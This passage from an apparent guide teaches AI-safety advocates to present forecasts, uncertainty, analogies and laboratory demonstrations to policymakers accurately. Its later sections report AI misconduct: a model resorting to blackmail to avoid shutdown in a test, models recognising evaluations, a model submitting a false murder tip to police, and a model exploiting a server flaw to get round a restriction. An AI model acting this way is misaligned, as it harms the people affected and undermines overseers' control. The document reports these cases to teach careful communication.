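On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 among people who saw only the estimate, 4.31 among those who saw the range, and 3.51 among those who read the vague sentence. The difference between the first two groups was small enough to be due to chance. The vague sentence also slightly lowered trust in the people who wrote the report, but a second experiment did not replicate this. A field test with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website fitted the general pattern that numerical ranges do little harm. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), a larger study of COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 participants, likewise found that a range slightly lowered trust in the number and did not affect trust in the source.

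The comparison is a little unfair to verbal statements, because readers can see the size of the uncertainty from a range but have to guess it from a vague sentence, and they seem to guess too high. People who read the vague sentence thought the unemployment figure was much more uncertain than people who saw the range, which was only about 5% either way. So writing "there is some uncertainty" makes readers trust the writer less and misleads them about the size of the uncertainty.

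An advocate who gives a range should also say what it means for the decision, for example that the site meets the regulator's limit at one end of the range but not at the other. Readers notice that a range exists but often can't tell whether it is wide. In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved the range for some people and doubled it for others, and this made little difference to how uncertain the number seemed.

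All these experiments used facts about the present with fairly narrow ranges. The ranges in AI forecasts can span decades, and people may be less forgiving of ranges that wide.

### Informing and recommending

In the 2020 *Nature* article "Five rules for evidence communication", Michael Blastland, David Spiegelhalter and colleagues argued that experts should aim to inform people, not persuade them. They wanted communicators to present harms and benefits even-handedly, disclose uncertainty, and say how good the evidence is. People have different values, so the same facts can reasonably lead them to different choices.

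Officials have to make decisions. An MP with four staff doesn't want a balanced survey of the literature, and someone who has studied a question for years but won't give an opinion is not much help.

An advocate can do both by stating the estimate, the recommendation and the point at which the recommendation would change. For the AI that might save £1,500 every half-hour by holding less reserve, an adviser could tell the operator, "We would accept this if the chance of an extra shortfall is below 1 in 600 per half-hour. We think it is about 1 in 2,000, but we have only one winter's data." An engineer who thinks the real figure is 1 in 300 can then properly use this advice to refuse.

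### The dispute over a probability of catastrophe

Nobody has a record of past cases from which to estimate the probability of the most serious AI risks. Many people in AI safety nevertheless give a personal probability of catastrophe, often called "p(doom)". Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should disregard these numbers.

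One argument is that a forecaster can justify a probability in three ways. The first is to use records of similar cases, as an insurer does, but there are no similar cases of human extinction caused by AI. The second is to calculate the probability from a theory. An astronomer can do this for asteroids because physics links the size of an impact to its frequency, but no comparable theory covers AI. The third is to rely on the forecaster's own judgement, which a sceptic might accept from someone with a good track record.

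Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a good record cannot show skill at judging very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything. One always reports it, while the other never reports a probability below 1%. Their forecasts differ only on rare events, and each difference barely changes their scores. Showing reliably that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A forecaster who exaggerated every remote risk could therefore keep an excellent reputation.

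Estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%. A quarter of them said 0.25% or less, and a quarter said 12% or more. The median among superforecasters, people with outstanding records of forecasting mostly geopolitical questions, was 0.38%. The two groups had months to persuade each other, but few people changed their minds.

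Policymakers may also misread the probabilities they receive. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her estimate of the risk from AI was only 15%. The UK's Health and Safety Executive would rule out an industrial site that posed a tiny fraction of that risk to its neighbours.

Defenders of forecasting answer that a government can't avoid the question, because whatever it does implies a view of the probability. Suppose a safeguard costs £200 million and would prevent one in ten of the AI disasters that could cost Britain £1 trillion or more this century. It is worth buying if the chance of such a disaster is above:

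$$\frac{200{,}000{,}000}{0.1 \times 1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.2\%$$

A government that refuses the safeguard is acting as if the chance is below 1 in 500, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks that doing nothing is neutral. But the refusal implies only an upper limit, and only if ministers accept the other figures. They may doubt that the safeguard would work, or object to who would pay for it. The limit also isn't evidence about AI, because it is inferred from the government's decision.

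The sum is more useful for showing when the disagreement matters. Extinction would cost more than £1 trillion, so both tournament medians are high enough to justify the £200 million safeguard. If the safeguard cost £2 billion, the threshold would be 2%. The experts' 3% would still justify it, but the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction would not unless the chance of lesser disasters were added. Advocates can therefore usually avoid the argument about p(doom) unless the measure they propose is expensive.

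Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar practical conclusion. They favour policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They add that a state needs reasons most people can accept before it restricts anyone's freedom, which is their strongest point against using p(doom) to justify a ban on releasing open models. But they also say governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which doesn't follow from the numbers being unreliable. A reader commented under the essay that uncertain estimates may be too low as well as too high, so a policy should also help if the risk is high.

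An employee of Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, defends forecasting in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, partly because probabilities let people track who has been right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for milestones people can check, but not for extinction. The record so far doesn't support their view that superforecasters deserve more weight than AI experts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This removes one reason for preferring the superforecasters' lower estimate of extinction risk, though it doesn't show who is right about that risk.

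### Two forecasts with different milestones

Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level are easier to check, and policymakers hear them often. The best known come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In April 2025 it published "AI 2027", a story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes far more capable than people by the end of that year. The group has revised its forecasts several times since. Where possible, the table gives each forecaster's median, the date by which they think the milestone is as likely as not to have happened.

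| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Kokotajlo: 2028. His co-author Eli Lifland: 2031 |
| January 2026 | The same | Kokotajlo: December 2030. Lifland: January 2035 |
| April 2026 | AI that a company would keep even if it meant losing all its software engineers | Kokotajlo: mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
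| August 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team working without AI | Kokotajlo: end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | The same | All authors: probably during 2027 |
| November 2026 | AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The first two rows come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and the third from its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The last three come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

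The November change was mainly due to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with AI itself responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. They reported that three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November, and admitted that they had not established why the model was wrong.

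The Forecasting Research Institute's panel appears to say something completely different. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert's date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is 2050, and the median superforecaster's is 2047.

The 2027 and 2050 dates are for different events, so comparing them would be a mistake. The 2027 date is for AI that does one kind of work, AI research, inside the company that built it. The 2050 date is for the panel's AGI, which must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. It must also outperform the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. An AI company could replace its researchers with AI years before anyone sells a system that can do the work of a tax lawyer, an air traffic controller and a hospital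 pharmacist.

The panel's 2050 date is also conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is the median date if they do. Together, these imply about a 40% chance that they will agree by 2050. The experts' date for a 25% chance, 2039, is conditional too, so the overall chance by then is about 20%. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions. The question is about what the panel will agree, which is easy to overlook. Readers found an error in how the Forecasting Research Institute had reported an earlier question of this kind, and the institute corrected the report, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

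Some of the disagreement remains. The last row of the table is the closest match to the panel's definition of AGI, but it sets a higher standard, since the AI must beat top experts. Yet the AI Futures Project gives it a 35–65% chance before 2028, while the panel's answers imply about a 20% chance of meeting an easier standard by 2039. The panel's requirements on price and availability explain a little of this gap, and timing may explain more. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, six months before the METR estimate changed so many minds at the AI Futures Project. Even then, the panel's forecasts looked slow. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, but before the survey closed, METR had already measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

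*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so a statement like "experts say 2050" leaves out both.

A fair briefing paragraph for a minister could read:

Forecasters disagree about how soon AI could do most skilled desk work. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about AI that is on general sale, affordable, and better than about nine in ten professionals at nearly all desk work. Their answers imply roughly a 20% chance of such AI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The two milestones differ, and the panel answered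 before recent evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but these differences do not explain the whole gap. Most forecasts of the past 18 months underestimated the speed of progress. We recommend measures that could be in place by the end of 2027 and would still be worthwhile if AI this capable does not arrive until 2050.

The last sentence is advice, and a minister who rejects it still has an accurate account of the disagreement.

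### Headline dates and what revisions cost

On 19 November 2026, the website Defense One published *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), whose headline continued "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year". A headline date like this is usually the start of a range. "May arrive as soon as" would be true whether the experts thought the chance was 5% or 60%.

The 2027 in "AI 2027" was the single most likely year, which statisticians call the mode. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, explained at the launch that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028. It suggested reading the story as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile for speed. For uncertain dates like these, the median is often well after the mode, because an event can come decades later than expected but not decades sooner. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) reports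 a later forecast by Kokotajlo. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave the milestone only a 27% chance of arriving by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would come after 2050.

When the group published longer forecasts around the start of 2026, several newspapers compared the old mode with new medians. Kokotajlo's own median for AI that matches top experts had moved by about two and a half years. But HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian report based on The Guardian's, told readers that he had changed his mind and that superintelligence was now due in 2034, which looks like a delay of seven years. The group accepted some of the blame, because it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently.

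Opponents dismissed the warnings before any revision and before 2027 had arrived. *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, the Slovenian version of an MIT Technology Review article by Lovely, reports that two White House advisers on AI, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, said the warnings were wrong after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025. Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was now effectively disproved.

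These few public reactions can't show how much credibility the forecasters lost overall. The date also brought them attention, and a story with dates is easier to remember as well as easier to mock. According to HotNews.ro, Vice President JD Vance referred to the scenario in an interview in May 2025. Lifland said on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group wrote the scenario because other people were making vague claims about what could happen without working them through.

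A reader can calculate how much a missed date should count against a forecaster. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance of a milestone before 2028 and another gives 5%, and you trust them equally. If 2028 begins without the milestone, you should favour the second by about two to one, because the second gave that result a 95% chance and the first gave it 50%. If the milestone is reached before 2028, you should favour the first by ten to one, though neither result would show that either forecaster was dishonest.

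Most people don't reason this way about a year they saw in a headline. Ord expects them to treat it as the point when they may start complaining that nothing has happened. He instead splits Kokotajlo's forecast by presidential term, with a 28% chance in the current one, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. This is probably the best format for politicians, who plan by terms of office, and it doesn't make any single year stand out. For a shorter version, Ord suggests saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. That wouldn't be a fair summary of the 2026 panel's forecast, which gave its version of AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039.

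Forecasters can also make revisions less damaging by reporting the same statistic for the same milestone each time and putting the old figure beside the new one. The AI Futures Project has changed its milestone several times, which makes its record hard to follow, but it does grade itself in public. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that estimate to about 75%. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) listed the "huge weaknesses" of their main forecasting method and introduced one they preferred. Other forecasters moved in the same directions at about the same times. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows forecast dates getting earlier in 2023–24, later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. An advocate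 who cites any of these forecasts should say when it was made and tell officials when it changes.

### Risks without a defensible number

Some risks have no agreed milestone and no useful record. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that this estimate would apply only to today's technology. Averaging opinions doesn't solve the problem. If half of a group says 10% and half says 0.01%, the average is about 5%, which nobody in the group believes. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates warns that averages mislead for this reason when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude.

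Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes describing the evidence separately from the guess. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so the evidence supports a 1/6 chance of rolling one, which Lohn calls the Belief. At most four sides could have a star, so the Plausibility is 4/6. Someone who insisted on a single probability might say 1/3, based on the three sides seen, but that wouldn't show how much is unknown, which is the gap between 1/6 and 4/6.

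Experts who give very different probabilities may still agree on how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is. One study found a group of sceptics who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group who put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could rate the evidence for catastrophe at just 0.05%. The sceptics might rate the evidence against it at about 50%, and the concerned group at only 0.15%. If the single probability counts only the evidence and ignores what people don't know, it is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 49.95), or 0.1%, for the sceptics and 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.15), or 25%, for the concerned group. The two groups would then be disagreeing about the reasons for reassurance, and debating those in front of a minister is more productive than debating 0.1% against 25%.

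Another problem is that the Plausibility figure depends on the rule used to combine experts' judgments. In Lohn's example, one imaginary expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and 85% certain that it won't happen, and another is 20% and 80% certain. One standard rule gives a Plausibility of about 4%, and another gives 32%. Experts would also have to guess these new quantities, and they have less practice at this than at guessing probabilities. The most useful part of the proposal is the two extra questions it gives officials: how strong is the evidence that something will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't?

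An advocate can answer both without inventing a percentage. For the imaginary battery site, a statement about an AI that learns to exploit errors in its world model might read:

> We cannot give a defensible probability that the controller will find a gap in our description of the site and exploit it. In simulation, 2 of the 40 controllers we trained did this. After we closed the gap they had used, none did. We do not know whether other gaps exist, or whether a more capable controller would find them. A separate cut-out and a wall would cost £30,000. If we value preventing a death at £1 million, and assume that such a failure would kill one person and that these precautions would almost certainly prevent it, they are worth the money when the chance of the failure over twenty years is above about 3%. We recommend fitting them, and the law may require them even if the chance is lower.

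The regulator can ask for another 400 simulated controllers, dispute the £1 million, or order the cut-out that afternoon.

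## Using comparisons, stories and demonstrations

A regulator can act on "2 of the 40 controllers we trained did this", but hardly anyone will repeat it to a colleague. People remember stories and comparisons more easily. A politician who has to explain a proposal will probably use one even if the advocate hasn't offered any, so it is safer for the advocate to offer one that leaves people with true beliefs.

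### Stories and facts in legislators' inboxes

AI policy is technical, so advocates often assume they should open with expert information. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested this assumption on about 7,300 US state legislative offices. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to send each office one of six emails, chosen at random. Each email contained a story, expert information or only background on the think tank, and emphasised either technological competition or the ethics of AI. The competition story was about the rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

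Schiff and Schiff then counted who clicked on the story or fact sheet, and who signed up for or attended a webinar that December. Compared with the background emails, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information raised it by 28%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. Neither emphasis drew more engagement than the other in either party. Engagement was higher in better-resourced legislatures and in states that had not yet passed any laws on AI.

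These percentages are relative. If 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the background email, 134 would have responded to a story and 128 to expert information. A click also takes only a second, and a member of staff may have made it. The experiment measured attention but didn't measure what anyone believed afterwards or how they voted. Zelizer's count of cosponsored bills is a much harder test. The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT came out, when an email about AI was still a novelty in most of these offices.

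So an advocate can open with a true story without losing the legislators who prefer facts. Williams's arrest shows that a false match can put an innocent man in jail, but not how often this happens. Legislators who hear only the story have to guess, so the advocate should give the figure soon afterward.

### Comparisons with other technologies

A comparison gives listeners many beliefs at once, including some the speaker didn't intend. Each of the common comparisons in AI safety has a different weakness.

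**Nuclear power.** A serious accident at a nuclear plant is very unlikely in any given year, but it could harm people who never agreed to the risk. The same is true of the AI systems that worry safety researchers, and nuclear operators already have to argue that a plant is safe before they run it. But scientists have measured the physics of reactors for decades, and a government knows where all its reactors are. A developer can copy software to a thousand sites and change it within hours. Experts can't calculate the risk from a frontier model as they do for a reactor, but the comparison may lead listeners to think they can. "Nuclear" also makes people think of weapons, so anyone who means power stations should say so. And a minister who believes that regulation made nuclear power too expensive may hear the comparison as a proposal to do the same to AI.

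**Aircraft.** An airliner is closer to the town battery's controller, because both must keep responding to changing conditions and both have backups. Passengers also trust airliners without being able to inspect them. Much of that trust comes from a long record of investigators finding the causes of crashes and regulators then making other aircraft safer.

In his Future of Life Institute interview, Dalrymple conceded that in both nuclear power and aviation "many fatal accidents occurred" before engineers worked out their safety techniques. He said it would be too dangerous to learn this way from AI capable of causing a catastrophe. The techniques also suit narrow, well-defined uses, and he thought it very hard to extend them to a general-purpose system, so Safeguarded AI concentrates on special-purpose controllers. He added that AI engineers can borrow mature methods from other industries,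 an advantage that aviation's pioneers mostly lacked.

Saying that AI will be "as safe as flying" suggests that it will reach that level of safety by following aviation's procedures, without the deaths that taught people what those procedures should be. A more careful version is: "We want to check this controller before it runs anything, as regulators check a new aircraft before it carries passengers. Regulators learned much of what to check from crashes, and we are trying to learn it from simulations instead."

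Comparing AI to a bridge can leave people thinking that one thorough inspection before deployment is enough. Dalrymple pointed out that civil engineers had safety methods before aviation began, but that these were for structures that stay still. An AI that runs a battery may choose a new action every five minutes, and if it was trained to maximise the battery's earnings, it might find and exploit a mistake in its designers' calculations.

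Still, comparing it to a bridge's weight limit is the easiest way to explain a conditional guarantee. People don't call a bridge unsafe because it has a ten-tonne limit, and they understand that the engineers promise nothing to a thirty-tonne lorry. The range of demand in the battery's world model is the same kind of limit. Bridges also show what can happen when a model leaves something out. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in 1940, four months after it opened, in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. Its designers had allowed for much stronger winds pushing steadily against it, but not for wind that would make the deck twist.

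Comparing AI to medicines helps answer people who object that nobody understands how a neural network works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers explained how it relieves pain, and regulators still approve drugs mainly because trials show that they work. The comparison supports testing AI in stages and selling it only after someone independent has seen the results.

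Comparing AI testing to clinical trials can give people the false belief that a system that has passed its trials is safe. The tablet in the pharmacy is the same as the one in the trial, but a developer may retrain an AI system every few months. AI models also often detect that they are being tested, whereas a tablet can't react to being in a trial. The comparison is also a poor choice for Safeguarded AI, because the programme began from the objection that tests provide little evidence about conditions nobody tried. An advocate who promises "clinical trials for AI" is arguing for the method the programme was meant to improve on.

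AI researchers say that models are **"grown, not built"** to explain that no engineer writes a model's behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and the developers then have to find out what the model does. The phrase quickly corrects an assumption that García Martínez encountered in her briefings, that an engineer must have programmed whatever an AI does.

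It can also make AI sound like a living thing with its own drives, or suggest that nobody is to blame for what the AI does. Developers choose the data, what training rewards and whether to release the result. For the battery, the advocate can use both halves of the phrase: "Training grew the part that decides when to charge, and nobody can read it, but people built the short program that checks its proof, and your engineers can read every line of that program."

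### Describing AI as if it were a person

Describing an AI system with verbs such as "thinks" and "decides" compares it to a human. Critics worry that this wording makes people overestimate AI or trust it too much. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this concern on 815 people in the United States.

Of these, 718 read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either the language models behind chatbots or recommendation systems, which suggest what to watch or buy. Each set of articles had two versions. One said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, people answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether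 it will replace workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

The human-like wording made little difference. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. But everyone read the articles in one session, so Hou and colleagues can't rule out a small effect that builds up over years of reading headlines.

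The other 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they took a less positive view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make it safe. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if their view of AI's effect on society had changed than if it hadn't, and 37 times more probable for their confidence in testing. These ratios measure the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change. Surprisingly, the result on loss of control was inconclusive. The evidence favoured no change on the responsibility of users and developers or on the overall measure of jobs.

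The result on testing is less certain than its ratio suggests, because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the articles, always in the same order. The questions themselves could have caused some of the fall.

If it does hold, advocates who open with catastrophe and then ask for money to test AI models may weaken their listeners' faith in the remedy, so they should say what the tests can catch. The finding on wording is more convenient for advocates. Calling a controller "cunning" probably won't win anyone over in a single briefing, so they lose little by writing "the controller discharged the battery at full power whenever the thermometer failed".

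### Stories about the listener's own life

The story of Robert Williams's arrest is about someone other than the reader. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people respond more to a story in which they are the main character. Participants filled in a form about their circumstances, and an AI system wrote the opening of a scenario around them. They then continued the story for six or seven minutes. Whenever they paused, the AI suggested a few more words, which they could accept or ignore.

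In the first experiment, 333 of the 1,007 participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut grants for training doctors. In the second, 298 of the 894 participants wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. The others in each experiment formed two comparison groups of about the same size. One read a ready-made story on the same issue, and the other used the writing tool on an unrelated topic, such as meeting a celebrity. The researchers then asked how close the issue felt to people's own lives and measured their attitudes to the policy. The table gives the differences in standard deviations.

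| Effect of the personal scenario | Compared with reading a ready-made story | Compared with writing about something unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness: science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Closeness: satellite security | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Support: science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Support: satellite security | 0.54 | 0.67 |

A difference of 0.36 would move someone from the middle of the comparison group to about the 64th percentile, and 0.54 would move them to about the 71st. The scenarios made both issues feel closer by similar amounts, but they changed attitudes to satellites much more than attitudes to science funding.

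Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that more people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. In the first experiment, support was 0.32 standard deviations higher than with the ready-made story among people who knew little about the subject, and hardly different among the rest. Neither topic was AI, but by the same reasoning, a personal scenario might shift opinion more on an unfamiliar proposal, such as backup controllers for batteries, than on whether AI is dangerous, since many people already have a view on that.

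In the satellite experiment, 37% of participants' substantive criticisms were that the story was implausible, and one person called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". The 14-month wait helped some people picture the problem but made others doubt it. Some participants became so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy. Two said the AI had made up personal details, such as a phone call to an aunt who had died.

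People can feel close to a risk and still misjudge it. After spending seven minutes imagining an evening without card payments, someone may support more spending on satellite security without knowing how likely an attack is. The researchers acknowledge that the method could make an invented risk feel just as personal. They also asked their questions straight after the writing exercise, so nobody knows how long the effects last.

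An advocate at a public meeting could do something similar without any software. Many participants in the satellite experiment had been struck by how much they relied on satellites without knowing it. Residents near the battery could list what would stop working in their own homes if the power failed on a January evening, and someone might mention a stairlift or an oxygen machine. The advocate should then give the probability and connect the story to the proposal:

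> Our specification allows a fault at the battery at most about once in 2,700 years, if our assumptions about the street hold. Most faults would not cut off your power. If demand goes outside the range we assumed, a separate backup controller is meant to take over. We are asking the council to require this controller.

### Presenting a laboratory demonstration

Demonstrations let officials see a failure that would otherwise be hard to imagine. Anthropic says its case studies of AI misbehaviour provide "concrete anchor points" for abstract threats, so that developers can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. But researchers usually design the situation to provoke the behaviour, and people tend to leave that out when they retell the story.

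In May 2025 Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, posted on X that if the new Claude 4 models thought you were doing something "egregiously immoral", such as faking data in a drug trial, they would contact the press and regulators or try to lock you out of your systems. He later deleted the post because people were taking it out of context. BGR's *Claude 4 AI will try to report you to authorities* (2025) reports his explanation that this could not happen in normal use, and that it appeared in tests where researchers gave the model unusually free access to tools and "very unusual instructions". According to Anthropic's account of the model, these included something like "take initiative". The post left out these instructions, so readers could not have known about them. They belong in the first sentence, because that is the sentence people share.

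The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described a scenario in which Claude kept raising the alarm about a failed safety test after a simulated Anthropic chief executive told it to stop. The Bureau disclosed the simulation and reported doubts about what such staged scenarios can prove. The lead researcher answered that the findings still exposed serious gaps in control and accountability. That defence is reasonable, since a fire drill is also staged and can still reveal a locked exit. But telling a minister that "Claude defied Anthropic's chief executive" would be misleading, because it omits that the chief executive was simulated.

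Rates need a denominator. The Jerusalem Post wrote that Claude Opus 4 had attempted blackmail and other misconduct "in as many as 96% of tested scenarios". In Anthropic's study, 96% was the proportion of repeated runs of a single scenario in which the model resorted to blackmail. The newspaper's version suggests that Claude misbehaved in nearly every situation anyone tried, when in fact one situation produced blackmail nearly every time. The figure is also old, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on those tests. An accurate summary for late 2026 would be:

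In a 2025 test, Claude Opus 4 read a fictional company's emails, which suggested that the company would shut the model down and revealed that an executive was having an affair. The model used the affair for blackmail in 96% of runs. The researchers had designed the situation to see whether it would. The test shows that a model of that generation could do this, but not how often one would in an ordinary office.

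Nobody can convert a laboratory rate into a real-world one by assuming that models behave better when they know they are being watched. Models do often recognise tests. Willison, a software developer, quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which the company says it withheld full results from a set of extreme scenarios because the model had shown many clear signs of recognising the tests. Yet Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. The tests covered how an AI agent responds to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for did change the results, but correct and incorrect explanations had opposite effects.

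According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the models that did better in these tests also tended to do better in real use. An official can therefore use the results to compare two models, but not to predict how many of a company's customers will have a problem.

Advocates should include caveats with reassuring results, just as they would with alarming ones. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. After real cybersecurity incidents involving one of its models, Anthropic recreated the situation in simulation and found that two newer models took harmful actions substantially less often. But the newer models took those actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so the company was cautious about what the result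 meant for the real world.

### One incident told two ways

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described cases in which Claude had done things it should not have done on real websites, including government ones. Of these, a false tip about a murder attracted the most attention.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the task as "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a tip form. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing "someone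 matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description, and submitted the form without a name.

| Misleading | Accurate |
|---|---|
| An AI made up evidence about a murder. In July, Anthropic's Claude invented a sighting and submitted it to a Philadelphia police website, although its instructions told it not to submit anything destructive. Police did not find out for more than two months. | In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It was running a test in which it had to make up and carry out tasks on random web pages, and its instructions did not forbid submitting forms. Anthropic reported one such tip, which does not show how often this would happen. The tip ended up marked as spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic took ten weeks to notice it, and police called the delay in detecting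 and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal tests. |

Every sentence in the left-hand column is true, but together they suggest that Claude disobeyed an order and set out to deceive detectives. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that, in Anthropic's reading of the transcript, the model seemed to be producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone, though the company said further analysis might change its view. Anthropic has an interest in that explanation, so an advocate who repeats it should attribute it to Anthropic.

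Some news reports made the impression worse. UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip* said that Anthropic had told the model to fill in forms without submitting them. That instruction came from a different test, in which the same model submitted several forms by mistake because it expected another confirmation page. Merging the two cases made a gap in the instructions look like disobedience. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) called the model a "rogue AI", but mentioned that nobody had explicitly barred it from submitting forms.

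A developer could also mislead in the other direction, by calling the tip a testing error with no consequences. Anthropic wrote that the cases it had identified so far had "minimal real-world impact", and that appears to be true of this one. But Anthropic's precautions did not prevent the tip or catch it at the time. The police told reporters that police safeguards did not make it any less serious for an AI to present an invented tip as coming from someone with knowledge of a murder.

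The incident is good evidence for a duty to report such events quickly, like the one Britain's ministers proposed that month. It also shows how a specification can be incomplete. The instructions were a specification in plain English, and Claude followed them, unless "destructive" covers a false witness statement. A gatekeeper that enforced exactly those rules could have let the tip through.

The fake murder tip is weak evidence that AI systems evade restrictions, and the same report has better examples. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic classed most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. Search Engine Journal describes a test in which Claude Mythos Preview got an error message from a university's public analysis tool. Claude found a script on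 the server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, and discovered a flaw in that code. It then used the flaw to run commands on the university's server and finish its calculations. This story is harder to tell in a sentence than the fake murder tip, but it supports the claim that AI systems evade restrictions.

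## Leading with extreme risk or with goals the listener already has

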